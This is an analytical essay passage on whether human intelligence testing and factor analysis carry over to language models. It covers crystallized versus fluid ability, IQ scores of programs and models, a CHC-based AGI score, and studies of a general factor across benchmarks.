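Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, give a reason to think that learning from text provides both breadth and transfer. Language carries abstractions that people developed over many generations, and a learner who acquires the language acquires them too. For example, few people could invent a system for representing exact quantities, but children learn one along with the rest of their language. People without number words struggle with exact quantities even if they live in a numerate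 culture. Adults who lose language after a stroke also do worse on some non-verbal reasoning tests. A network that learns to predict text might therefore acquire general tools for reasoning as well as facts.

Experiments on small networks show that a network trained on examples can learn a general rule as well as memorize the examples. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 55 + 71 = 13. The network soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers examined the network and found that it had begun to treat the numbers as rotations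 around a circle. It learned this rule only when the training included a penalty on large parameters, which favours simple solutions.

A defender of the argument can answer that the network still does only one task. Its rule works for any sum modulo 113 but has not been shown to be useful for anything else, so the result is generalization within a task rather than transfer to a new one.

Beckmann and Queloz also discuss a mechanism that is harder to dismiss in this way, the induction head, which is a small circuit in a language model that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B. It helps a model complete "Michael" with "Jordan" in an article that has already mentioned Michael Jordan, but it also works on random sequences that never occurred in training. The model learned this procedure from data and can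 apply it to entirely new content, which is a very simple form of transfer.

So premise 3 is true as stated, but it does not follow that a model lacks transfer because its breadth came from large amounts of data. How much transfer a given amount of data produces is an empirical question. As Lupyan and colleagues themselves note, language models receive vastly more language than any person does, so a model may have real transfer but have gained very little of it per word.

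### One continuum or two abilities?

For Beckmann and Queloz, a model shows crystallized understanding when it applies a principle that it found during training, as the addition network does. It shows fluid understanding when it works out a new principle while answering and applies it at once. By this definition, a model's understanding can be fluid even though whatever it does with an unfamiliar problem uses machinery that it acquired in training. Beckmann and Queloz treat whether language models show fluid understanding as a separate question, which the addition experiment cannot settle.

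The line between crystallized and fluid ability is hard to draw in practice, which supports the reply that the two form a continuum. A network might learn that 55 + 71 = 13 modulo 113, then a rule for every such sum. It might also learn a procedure for continuing any repeated sequence, or one for guessing a rule from three examples and checking the guess against them. All of these come from training, and each applies to more new cases than the one before. The procedure for guessing rules would look like fluid ability to anyone who gave the network a puzzle. On this view, the difference between crystallized and fluid ability in a network is how general the learned procedure is.

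*Generalization or Memorization* (2025) takes the opposite view, that memorization and generalization are distinct solutions a network can reach rather than points on a continuum. The addition experiment gives this some support, because Nanda and colleagues could separate the circuit that computed the rule from the memorized answers by disabling different parts of the network. But a network can move gradually from one mechanism to the other. In this experiment, the rule formed while the network still relied on memorized answers, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped only later, as the penalty on large parameters removed those answers.

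This evidence concerns the difference between memorizing answers and applying a rule. Beckmann and Queloz count a learned rule as crystallized, so the boundary between crystallized and fluid intelligence lies between applying a learned rule and finding a new one. Distinct mechanisms for memorizing answers and applying a rule don't show that applying a learned rule and finding a new one also have distinct mechanisms.

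The same difficulty arises with people, since the boy in Horn's example doesn't switch from reasoning afresh to using a trick at any one puzzle. If the continuum view is right, testers should ask how far from its training a model can go before its performance drops, rather than whether it has fluid ability.

### How weak is the evidence?

Broad knowledge is weaker evidence of good transfer when systems with poor transfer often have it too. Suppose a tester starts out thinking that good and poor transfer are equally likely. Among people with similar schooling, suppose 90% of those with good transfer have broad knowledge but only 10% of those with poor transfer do. Seeing broad knowledge then raises the tester's estimate of good transfer from 50% to 90%. Among language models whose developers can buy data, the figures might be 95% and 80%, and the estimate would rise only to 0.95 / (0.95 +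 0.80), or 54%. These percentages are invented, but they show how breadth becomes weaker evidence when developers can easily buy data to add it. The argument gives no reason to think that a broad model transfers badly, because weak evidence for transfer is not evidence against it.

A language model's breadth can be evidence of transfer. If a model can write in a thousand formats about a thousand subjects, there are a million combinations, and the training text can't contain them all. A model that handles a random sample of them must be combining things it learned separately, which is transfer by definition. However, a person who knows how to write a limerick and knows some tax law has most of what a limerick about tax law requires, so in Chollet's terms the task has low generalization difficulty. Success over many combinations shows that a model can recombine what it has learned, but it is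 much weaker evidence of how the model would do on tasks whose method is missing from its training.

As with people, breadth becomes good evidence again when exposure is equal, for example when developers train two models of different design on the same text and compare them on new questions.

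## Giving human ability tests to machines

Comparing a language model with people is harder than comparing two models trained on the same text. The obvious method, giving the model a psychological test designed for people and looking up its score in a table of human results, works only if a given score indicates the same ability in a machine as in a person. This condition can fail even between two groups of people.

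### When equal scores mean different abilities

Measurement invariance is the condition that equal ability gives equal expected scores in both groups compared. Suppose a school sets an arithmetic test made of word problems. Some pupils grew up speaking the language of the test, and some are newcomers who began learning it last year. With ability measured in standard deviations from the average, the expected scores are

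home speakers: 20 + 5 × ability
newcomers: 16 + 5 × ability.

Newcomers lose four points at every level of ability because they misread some questions. A newcomer who scores 21 is therefore one standard deviation above average in arithmetic, while a home speaker with the same score is only 0.2 standard deviations above.

Analysts need several tests to detect the problem. A real difference in ability should appear on every test that depends on that ability, in proportion to the test's loading. If newcomers fall behind on word problems but match the home speakers on sums written in digits, weaker arithmetic can't explain the gap. Analysts fit a factor model to both groups twice, first letting the loadings and the starting points (20 and 16 in the example) differ between the groups, then forcing them to be equal. If the second model fits much worse, invariance has failed.

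Comparisons between generations raise the same question. The publishers of an IQ test give it to a standardization sample, set the sample's average at 100 and usually set the standard deviation at 15 points. When later samples take an old edition, they nearly always average well above 100. This rise, called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn, was about three points per decade in the United States.

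Scores on tests without words have risen the most over time, which suggests that these tests don't escape the influence of culture. British children gained 14 IQ points on Raven's matrices between 1942 and 2008, while gains in vocabulary, arithmetic and general information were small. A 2015 meta-analysis of nearly four million people by Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek estimated yearly gains of 0.41 points on fluid tests and 0.21 on crystallized ones.

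Such gains mean that, by the norms of 1997, the average American of 1932 had an IQ of about 80 and nearly a quarter of the population counted as "deficient". In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found that the gains were not measurement invariant, so people of equal ability from different generations could expect different scores on some of the tests. In Flynn's example of how this might happen, a modern test-taker asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common says that both are mammals, while someone a century ago might have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. The older answer earns less credit, although it need not come from worse reasoning. Reasoning may still have improved over the century, but the gain in points does not measure by how much.

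### A short program with an average IQ

Machines differ from people much more than one generation differs from another. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, showed this with a program of about 960 lines that Sanghi wrote as an undergraduate project. The program identified each question's type by searching for keywords such as "number" and "sequence". For a number series, it tried a few rules, such as adding a constant, multiplying by a constant or adding the two previous numbers. For questions that ask for letters to complete two words, it searched a word list. It could not handle picture questions and several other types, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score from guessing on those questions, such as a quarter of a point when there were four options.

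Sanghi and Dowe's program scored between 59 and 112.5 on 12 tests from books and websites, with an average of 96.27 and eight scores above 100. Yet a small change in the wording of a question could make the program fail, and they had to reformat most questions before entering them.

A person who can continue number series well enough to score an IQ of 96 can almost certainly also follow a conversation and learn a new job, because abilities correlate across people. The program got the same score but could only answer a few types of test question. Its score was an accurate count of correct answers, but the conclusions people usually draw from such a score were false for the program.

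In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed giving human ability tests to machines. IBM's program Watson had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and Detterman offered to have the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence* develop a special test battery that would give Watson a real IQ. At the lower level of his challenge, programmers would know the types of test in advance. At the higher level they would not, and only a computer that passed this level could count as "truly intelligent". Detterman anticipated Chollet's point that a task should be new to the developer as well as to the system.

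Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, agreed that IQ tests suited this purpose better than chess or quiz shows, but raised three objections. The first was that psychologists could always choose puzzles that people solve and current programs don't, then replace them as programs improved. A test built this way would measure how human a test-taker is rather than how intelligent. Websites already choose tests this way when they use CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors must read to prove they are human.

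They also pointed out that there is no normative population of machines, so the term "average machine" has no meaning. Psychologists call an item hard when few people solve it, but an engineer can build a machine that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones.

Their remaining objection was that g loadings do not carry over from people to machines. Series completion has a high loading in people, yet a student's program could do it. Reading distorted text takes people no thought and presumably has a very low loading, but the software of the time could not do it.

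As a remedy, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggested defining difficulty mathematically. Hernández-Orallo had already built a test of sequences graded by the length of the shortest program that generates each one. People's results on it correlated strongly with their IQ scores. But Sanghi's program did slightly better than people on this test too, so a mathematical definition of difficulty did not prevent a special-purpose program from scoring well.

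The objection about populations is somewhat weaker now that there are many language models. For example, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 of them. But a test's factor loading across models need not resemble its loading across people.

### An AGI score built on the CHC model

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies human ability testing to machines. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its abilities and its skill at them. The list of abilities comes from the CHC model, and McGrew is a co-author. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from 16 broad abilities and dropped six physical or sensory ones, such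 as smell and touch. The result is ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that earns all 100 is an AGI.

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
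| Working memory | Holding and changing lists, sounds, images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognizing, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting | 3 | 3 |
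| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earns 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, the domains that depend most on what a system has already learned. But reasoning improved more than any other domain between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The total score rose by 30 points, ten of which came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing.

In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the total of 57 is for a system from 2025 rather than the best systems released since then.

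Hendrycks and colleagues warn that strength in one domain can hide weakness in another, and they call workarounds that do this "capability contortions". For example, a model without long-term memory can still summarize the ending of a draft novel it discussed with a user yesterday if the software pastes that conversation into its input. The model is then using working memory in place of long-term storage, which becomes inefficient and unreliable once the record covers weeks of work. Similarly, a model that often invents facts will invent fewer when it can search the web, but its own recall doesn't improve.

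*A Definition of AGI* tests long-term memory without outside tools, and GPT-5 scores zero. *A Bad Definition of AGI* calls this result unsurprising and objects that a system could be an AGI without passing the test, since it might do the same things by a workaround. The objection is sound if the question is what a system can do for its user. People use diaries and libraries, and we don't consider them less competent for it. But someone who wants to know how a system will cope when the workaround fails needs the result without tools.

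The score also depends on how graders adapt each test. One point in the reasoning domain is for inferring an unstated rule from feedback, as in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards by colour, shape or number, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 received zero for this point. Haznitrama and colleagues gave a version of the test to ten models, including GPT-5, and found that more of them reached the human range on it than on the study's matrix and spatial working memory tests. They showed the models a record of all earlier moves at every turn, which other graders might not do. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different totals, because their definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions.

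### What equal weighting hides

Scoring each domain out of ten gives more weight to abilities that the list splits into several domains. Acquired knowledge and skill have three domains, while reasoning on unfamiliar problems, or fluid ability, has only one, even though it is the broad ability closest to g in people. The following table shows the totals recalculated from the published domain scores under other rules.

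| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten domains with equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics count as one domain | 19% | 47% |
| Reasoning counts for half, the other nine share the rest | 15% | 63% |
| Average the square roots of the scores, then square the result | 15% | 49% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |

The first three rules let a high score in one domain make up for a low score in another. Averaging the square roots of the scores allows less of this. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* combines results over a range of such rules, from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-5 about 24%.

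The right rule depends on whether one ability can make up for another in the work at hand. A translator can do without a sense of rhythm, but an assistant who forgets every instruction overnight is hard to employ. Even so, the geometric mean is too strict, because a zero on any one ability makes the whole score zero. Some people with brain damage can no longer form lasting memories but still reason normally, and few would say that they have no general intelligence.

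Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their weights one of many possible choices, and they point out that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that the human research behind the CHC model cannot settle these choices. Decades of factor analysis support the list of abilities, but not the weights, the adaptation of the tests or the rule for adding up the results.

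### A paradox that comes from the scoring

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, November 2025) seems to show that human tests fail completely on language models. Reddy gave models questions on fluid reasoning, crystallized knowledge, quantitative reasoning, and reading and writing, and their IQ scores ranged from 85.0 to 121.4. The abstract mentions nine models, but one appears twice in the list and the results cover eight.

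Reddy scored each answer in two ways. Binary scoring gives 1 if the answer matches the expected one exactly and 0 otherwise. The other method uses a second language model to judge whether the answer contains the right idea. If the expected answer is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital of France is Paris," it gets 0 from binary scoring and 1 from the judge. According to the abstract, models with above-average IQs had binary accuracy near zero on crystallized tasks.

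The results tables contradict the abstract. All eight models score 100% on binary accuracy for crystallized questions, while the judge's scores range from 25% to 62%. The low binary scores are in other areas, and the lowest, averaging about 10%, are in reading and writing.

This pattern suggests a fault in the scoring rather than a gap in the models. Exact matching is stricter than the judge, so an answer that passes it should nearly always satisfy the judge too. But on crystallized questions, every answer from every model passed exact matching, including many that the judge marked wrong. A mistake in the scoring program or the answer key could easily produce this, for example by counting every answer as a match. Reddy calculates that the probability of eight perfect scores on 50 questions by chance is about 1 in 10¹²⁰, and concludes that human frameworks cannot apply to machines. But the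 calculation assumes that each answer has a 50% chance of being correct, and it does not estimate the probability of a scoring error.

The IQ scores are no more trustworthy. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest, 121.4, although the judge rated it below Claude Opus 4.1 in all four areas. A second statistical method gave it 80.7. Four other models have IQs of exactly 85, 100 or 115 by both methods. These are the average and one standard deviation on either side of it, so they look more like default values than measurements.

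Reddy is right that exact matching penalizes models for wordy answers. A tester can avoid most of this penalty by asking for one-word answers. The study gives no reason to think the models lacked crystallized knowledge.

### Two machines, two opposite profiles

Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 language models a self-scoring IQ test published in 1996. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, reports that the smallest models, with about seven billion parameters, scored between 89 and 110, and the largest scored between 111 and 131.

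The models' results varied widely with the type of question. The best models scored about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly but only 53% of the numerical ones. No model solved more than 20% of the missing-number puzzles, and none solved any of the puzzles that involved counting shapes in an overlapping pattern.

Sanghi's 960-line program did well on tests of number patterns and badly on tests of language and general knowledge. A small language model can have about the same IQ with almost the opposite strengths. Human profiles are uneven too, but the positive manifold limits how uneven they usually are, so one number can summarize a person fairly well.

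Instructions also changed the scores. Microsoft's Bing Chat ran its creative, precise and balanced modes on the same model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored highest, at up to 132, and the balanced mode lowest. In another experiment, a small model improved when a large model criticized its answers, and a large model did worse when a small one criticized it. A score therefore measures a model together with its instructions and the software around it.

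These figures call for some caution. A test published in 1996 may well be in the training text. The models Petrova names are also old, and scores have been rising. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) reports a steep upward trend in scores on an online Mensa test and on offline tests.

### What human norms can and cannot say

A test's norms directly support claims about how a model ranks against people. If a model scores 115, it answered more questions correctly than about 84% of the people in the standardization sample. This comparison is useful when the questions resemble the work the model will do, such as correcting spelling.

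Even a rank becomes outdated as human scores change. If scores had kept rising by three points per decade, the average person today would score about 109 on a test standardized in 1996, and a model that scored 111 would be barely above today's average. Gains have slowed or reversed in some countries, so the correction may be smaller.

A norm also applies only to the form of the test that people took. Testers often convert Raven's matrices into text for models that handle images badly, and Haznitrama and colleagues examined the effect. People answer about 81% of the picture versions correctly, but in a pilot, nine people who had to write out their answers to text versions averaged only 44.4%, with a standard deviation of 18.3 points. Models did better on text than on images. GPT-5 got 60.5% of the written-answer text items right, which is well below average by the picture norm but 0.88 standard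 deviations above average by the text norm, an IQ of about 113. However, the text norm comes from only those nine people.

Adapting a test can also remove part of what it measures in people. In a spatial working-memory test, participants open boxes to find hidden tokens and must remember which boxes they have already tried. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a written record of their moves, so remembering was most of their difficulty. Language models receive that record as part of their input. Several still scored near zero on the harder picture version, and GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture. A low score, which suggests poor memory in a person, may therefore mean that a model misread the picture.

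IQ is useful because it supports inferences beyond a person's rank, and those inferences depend on correlations among people. A high vocabulary score is good evidence of a person's general ability, but data from people can't show whether the same is true of language models. Before using a model's score on matrix puzzles to predict how well it will handle other unfamiliar problems, researchers have to give many models both kinds of task and measure how the scores correlate.

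## The general factor among language models

Developers and outside testers publish scores for hundreds of language models on the same benchmarks, so researchers can check whether abilities correlate across models without using human tests. If models resemble people, their scores will show a positive manifold, meaning that scores on all the benchmarks correlate positively, and a general factor. If fluid and crystallized ability (Gf and Gc) are also distinct in models, scores on reasoning benchmarks should correlate more with one another than with scores on knowledge benchmarks.

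### Three factors from 29 models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published what they believed was the first analysis of this kind. They used the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The scores correlated at 0.56 on average, and the researchers summarized them with three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning.

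The comprehension and reasoning factors correlated at 0.51 and look rather like Gc and Gf. Recall of facts loaded on comprehension, while arithmetic word problems and abstract pattern puzzles loaded on reasoning. But TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark that the team had labelled as a test of knowledge, had the highest loading on reasoning.

The reasoning factor mostly describes how two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT differed from the other 27 models. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning, on a scale where the average model scores about 0, and the next best model scored 1.04. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, as Burnell and colleagues expected with only 29 language models.

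### Twelve tests and 591 models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample. In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of these were near copies, because a developer can adjust someone else's model slightly and upload it under a new name. Ilić and Gignac removed the copies in stages until 591 models remained. Their results were much the same with 1,599 or 2,415 models.

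One study used 12 tests chosen to measure four broad abilities from the CHC model. Nine of the tests used questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Intended ability | Tests |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene); GSM8K (school arithmetic in words); elementary mathematics |
| Quantitative knowledge | Three sets of mathematics questions, one of them on algebra, statistics and econometrics |
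| Reading and writing | European history; US history; WinoGrande (deciding which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence) |
| Specific knowledge | Law, ethics and philosophy; health; miscellaneous facts |

All the tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. The usual average among people is 0.45 to 0.50.

Ilić and Gignac planned a factor model with a general factor above the four abilities. When they fitted it, two of the abilities had negative variances, which is impossible. The general factor would have had to explain more than 100% of the differences in those abilities. They then tried models with one factor and then two, but both fitted badly.

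The final factor model had a general factor for all 12 tests and a smaller factor for the six tests of knowledge and reading. It also allowed extra correlations within three pairs of similar tests. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, and its loadings ranged from 0.64 to 0.96.

The questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics had the highest loading on the general factor, 0.96. The general factor therefore explained 92% of the variance in that test, and because the test's reliability was 0.93, this was almost all of its reliable variance. This doesn't prove that mathematics is the core of general ability in models, because only the knowledge and reading tests had a group factor of their own. The mathematics tests therefore had the same advantage as the reasoning tests in the Swedish job-training study.

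The design of the tests helps explain why the general factor was stronger than in people. Half of the tests had 300 or more questions, and models don't get tired, so the scores contained very little measurement error. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. The battery was also narrow, with no tests of spatial ability, memory or speed. The verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so the narrow battery accounts for some of the difference but probably not all of it.

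### Were the fluid tests fluid?

Tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly with one another than with other tests. The three tests that Ilić and Gignac labelled fluid correlated with one another at only 0.55 on average, well below the average for the whole battery, mainly because of HellaSwag.

| Test | Intended ability | Correlation with HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Reading and writing | 0.95 |
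| Miscellaneous facts | Specific knowledge | 0.86 |
| Law, ethics and philosophy | Specific knowledge | 0.85 |
| Health | Specific knowledge | 0.83 |
| US history | Reading and writing | 0.82 |
| European history | Reading and writing | 0.79 |
| Algebra, statistics and econometrics | Quantitative knowledge | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | Fluid reasoning | 0.58 |
| High-school mathematics | Quantitative knowledge | 0.54 |
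| Elementary mathematics | Fluid reasoning | 0.45 |
| Elementary mathematics, other questions | Quantitative knowledge | 0.37 |

HellaSwag therefore groups with reading and knowledge rather than with the other two fluid tests. This is plausible because a model that has read many everyday scenes can pick the most likely ending without working anything out. In one item, a dog runs around to avoid a bath, and the model must choose what the woman with the bucket does next. Burnell and colleagues labelled HellaSwag as domain knowledge, and in their analysis it loaded on comprehension.

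The other two fluid tests consisted of mathematics questions. Ilić and Gignac divided MMLU's elementary mathematics questions between fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge according to what each question seemed to require. But as with Horn's hospital puzzle, the wording of a question doesn't show whether a model reasons from scratch or uses a practised method.

Ilić and Gignac considered none of their tests a relatively pure measure of fluid intelligence, and they did not treat the lack of a separate fluid factor as evidence that fluid intelligence and the general factor are the same in models. They chose to call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence". In an earlier paper, Gignac had argued that language models' scores might reflect achievement, meaning expertise gained through training, rather than intelligence. Ilić and Gignac left that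 question open.

### How release dates alone can produce a general factor

The general factor in people may come from a common cause, from overlapping processes, or from abilities that help one another grow. Among language models, it may also arise because newer models tend to be better at everything.

Suppose developers release models at a steady rate over three years, and the average score on each of five benchmarks rises by 20 points a year. Each model's score on a benchmark is the average for its release date plus a random deviation, and its deviations on different benchmarks are unrelated. Among models released on the same day, a good score on one benchmark therefore does not help predict scores on the others.

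Over the three years, the average rises by 60 points. The variance of evenly spread values is their range squared, divided by 12, so the trend adds 60² / 12 = 300 to the variance of each benchmark. If the chance deviations have a variance of 75 (a standard deviation of about 8.7 points), any two benchmarks correlate at 300 / (300 + 75) = 0.8. The first principal component then accounts for

(1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5 = 84%

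of the variance. If the deviations have a variance of 300 (a standard deviation of about 17 points), the benchmarks correlate at 0.5 and the component accounts for 60%. Either result looks like strong general ability, although these models have no such ability by construction.

The effect depends on how long a period the sample covers.

| Period of release | Correlation, small deviations | First component | Correlation, large deviations | First component |
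|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 0.80 | 84% | 0.50 | 60% |
| One year | 0.31 | 45% | 0.10 | 28% |
| Six months | 0.10 | 28% | 0.03 | 22% |

With five benchmarks the first component can't fall below 20%, so in a six-month sample the trend hardly matters.

Scores on real benchmarks also show a strong trend over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Developers had not reported most of the possible scores, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with results on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions). Release date explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores.

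The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component still accounted for 77%, and all the correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71.

Removing the release-date trend lowers the first component's share of the variance by only 13 points, from 90% to 77%, because the 77% is a share of the variance that remains, which is less than half of the original. A first component of 90% implies, roughly, that the benchmarks correlate at about 0.88. If release date explains about 60% of the variance in a typical benchmark, something else that the benchmarks share explains about 28%, and the remaining 12% is specific to the benchmark. Release date is therefore the largest source of the general factor in Krakauer's data, but not the only one.

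Release date probably matters less in Ilić and Gignac's sample, because the middle half of their models were uploaded to the website within about 99 days of one another. Upload date is only a rough guide to a model's age, but so short a period gives little time for a trend to appear.

### Size and the general factor

Those 591 models differed greatly in size. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with its score on the general factor. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradual after that. The smaller factor for knowledge and reading correlated with size at only 0.11. Larger models can still know more than small ones, because that factor contains only what the knowledge and reading tests share beyond the general factor, and most of the benefit of size is in the general factor.

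Burnell and colleagues found that the logarithm of model size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and 0.51 with reasoning. That would fit the idea that size helps knowledge more than reasoning, but with only 29 models the margins of error are wide, and the true correlations could easily be equal.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2026) argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns analysed 4,395 models from Hugging Face on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set on which earlier models had done no better than the average human. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of parameters, the correlation fell to 0.48.

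Three-quarters of the average correlation therefore remained. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task, so something else must also make some models better than others across many tasks. Parameter count is an imperfect measure of how much a developer spent on a model, because two models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of text. Kearns's evidence supports the weaker claim that size is one of several causes of the general factor.

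### Did the general factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

Krakauer's title comes from a comparison of four periods on four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

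He attributes the fall to a change in how developers improve models. Until early 2024, he argues, every laboratory made its models larger and trained them on more text, so all abilities rose together. Then laboratories began to specialize, and from September 2024 some released models that reason at length before answering. If reasoning training improves some abilities much more than others, the general factor should weaken.

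But the last figure in the table is almost uninformative because it rests on four models. To see what unrelated benchmarks would produce, Krakauer shuffled the scores 10,000 times. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component explained 64% or more of the variance in one shuffle in twenty, and chance produces such values even more often with only four models. He acknowledges that the four-model result cannot be tested for significance.

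The fall from 92% to 80% has better support, since both periods have seven or eight models, but it has at least two other possible causes. One is a trend over time, which could raise the correlations more in the earlier period because that period lasted 13 months and the later one six. Krakauer dismisses this possibility, arguing that there is almost no trend within six months, but only the later period was that short.

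The other possible cause is that the models had become more alike. Many scores were close to the maximum by 2024, which left less room for models to differ. For example, if the models' general level at first contributes 9 units of variance to each benchmark and specific skills contribute 1, the benchmarks correlate at 0.9 and the first component accounts for 92.5% of the variance. If the spread of general levels then halves, its variance falls to 2.25, the correlation falls to 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.69, and the component accounts for 77%, even though the models' specific skills vary as much as before. Tests given to people also correlate less strongly when the people in the sample have similar ability.

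Krakauer also analysed the models cumulatively, adding them one at a time in order of release. On the four benchmarks, the first component explained more than 90% of the variance throughout, though the early models dominate such an analysis, so a late change would not show.

### Depth of search and breadth of recall

Krakauer suggests that models released from September 2024 onwards reveal a second dimension, separating "depth of search", which he associates with MATH and GPQA, from "breadth of recall", which he associates with MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. This sounds much like the distinction between fluid and crystallized ability. However, GPQA was not among the four benchmarks he analyzed, so the analysis cannot show where it belongs. Krakauer also reports an eigenvalue (the amount of variance a component accounts for) of 1.88 for the second component, which can't be right. The eigenvalues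 of four benchmarks add up to 4, and the first component accounts for 64% of that, or 2.56, which leaves at most 1.44 for the second.

The better evidence for this grouping comes from the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks. After removing the first component, Krakauer found that MATH and GPQA still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, while most other pairs correlated negatively. But these groups don't match the distinction between fluid and crystallized ability. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems and HumanEval of programming tasks, so neither is mainly a test of recall. GPQA requires a lot of scientific knowledge, yet it is grouped with the competition mathematics in MATH. A split between reasoning and knowledge should put GSM8K and MATH in one group and the two exams, MMLU and GPQA, in the other. MATH and GPQA were harder for the models of this period than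 GSM8K and HumanEval, so the groups may reflect difficulty instead.

Krakauer also concludes from the negative correlations that, once the general factor is removed, models gain one skill at the expense of another. But removing the first component produces negative correlations automatically. All the benchmarks have nearly the same weight here, so removing it amounts to subtracting each model's own average. This leaves five differences from that average, one per benchmark, which must add up to zero. If they vary equally, their average correlation is −0.25, whatever the models are like. Krakauer found −0.24, so the average is not evidence of a trade-off, although the differences between pairs may still be meaningful.

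Krakauer's account of earlier work should also be treated with caution. He expands AGA, which Ilić and Gignac use for artificial general ability, as "Artificial General Achievement". They left open whether achievement or intelligence better describes models and attributed the missing fluid factor to their tests, but Krakauer reports that they chose achievement, found a good fit to crystallized ability and found little evidence of fluid ability. He also considers his 77% comparable with their 66%, but his figure is the share of variance explained by a first component and theirs is the share explained by a factor. Their tests correlated at 0.73 on average, so a first component in their data would explain about 75%.

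### A second component that follows one company

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on 39 benchmarks into a single index of capability. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a component analysis of the data behind the index, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar. This share is much smaller than Krakauer's 90%, probably because the benchmarks are more varied, including visual puzzles and games as well as mathematics and programming.

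The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Operating a computer and playing a factory-building game had high positive weights, while the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, and tests of video understanding had negative weights. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

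The component seems to reflect Anthropic's choice to work on models that write software and operate tools. It does not separate reasoning from knowledge, since the five lowest models include both GPT-4o, which answers directly, and o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length first.

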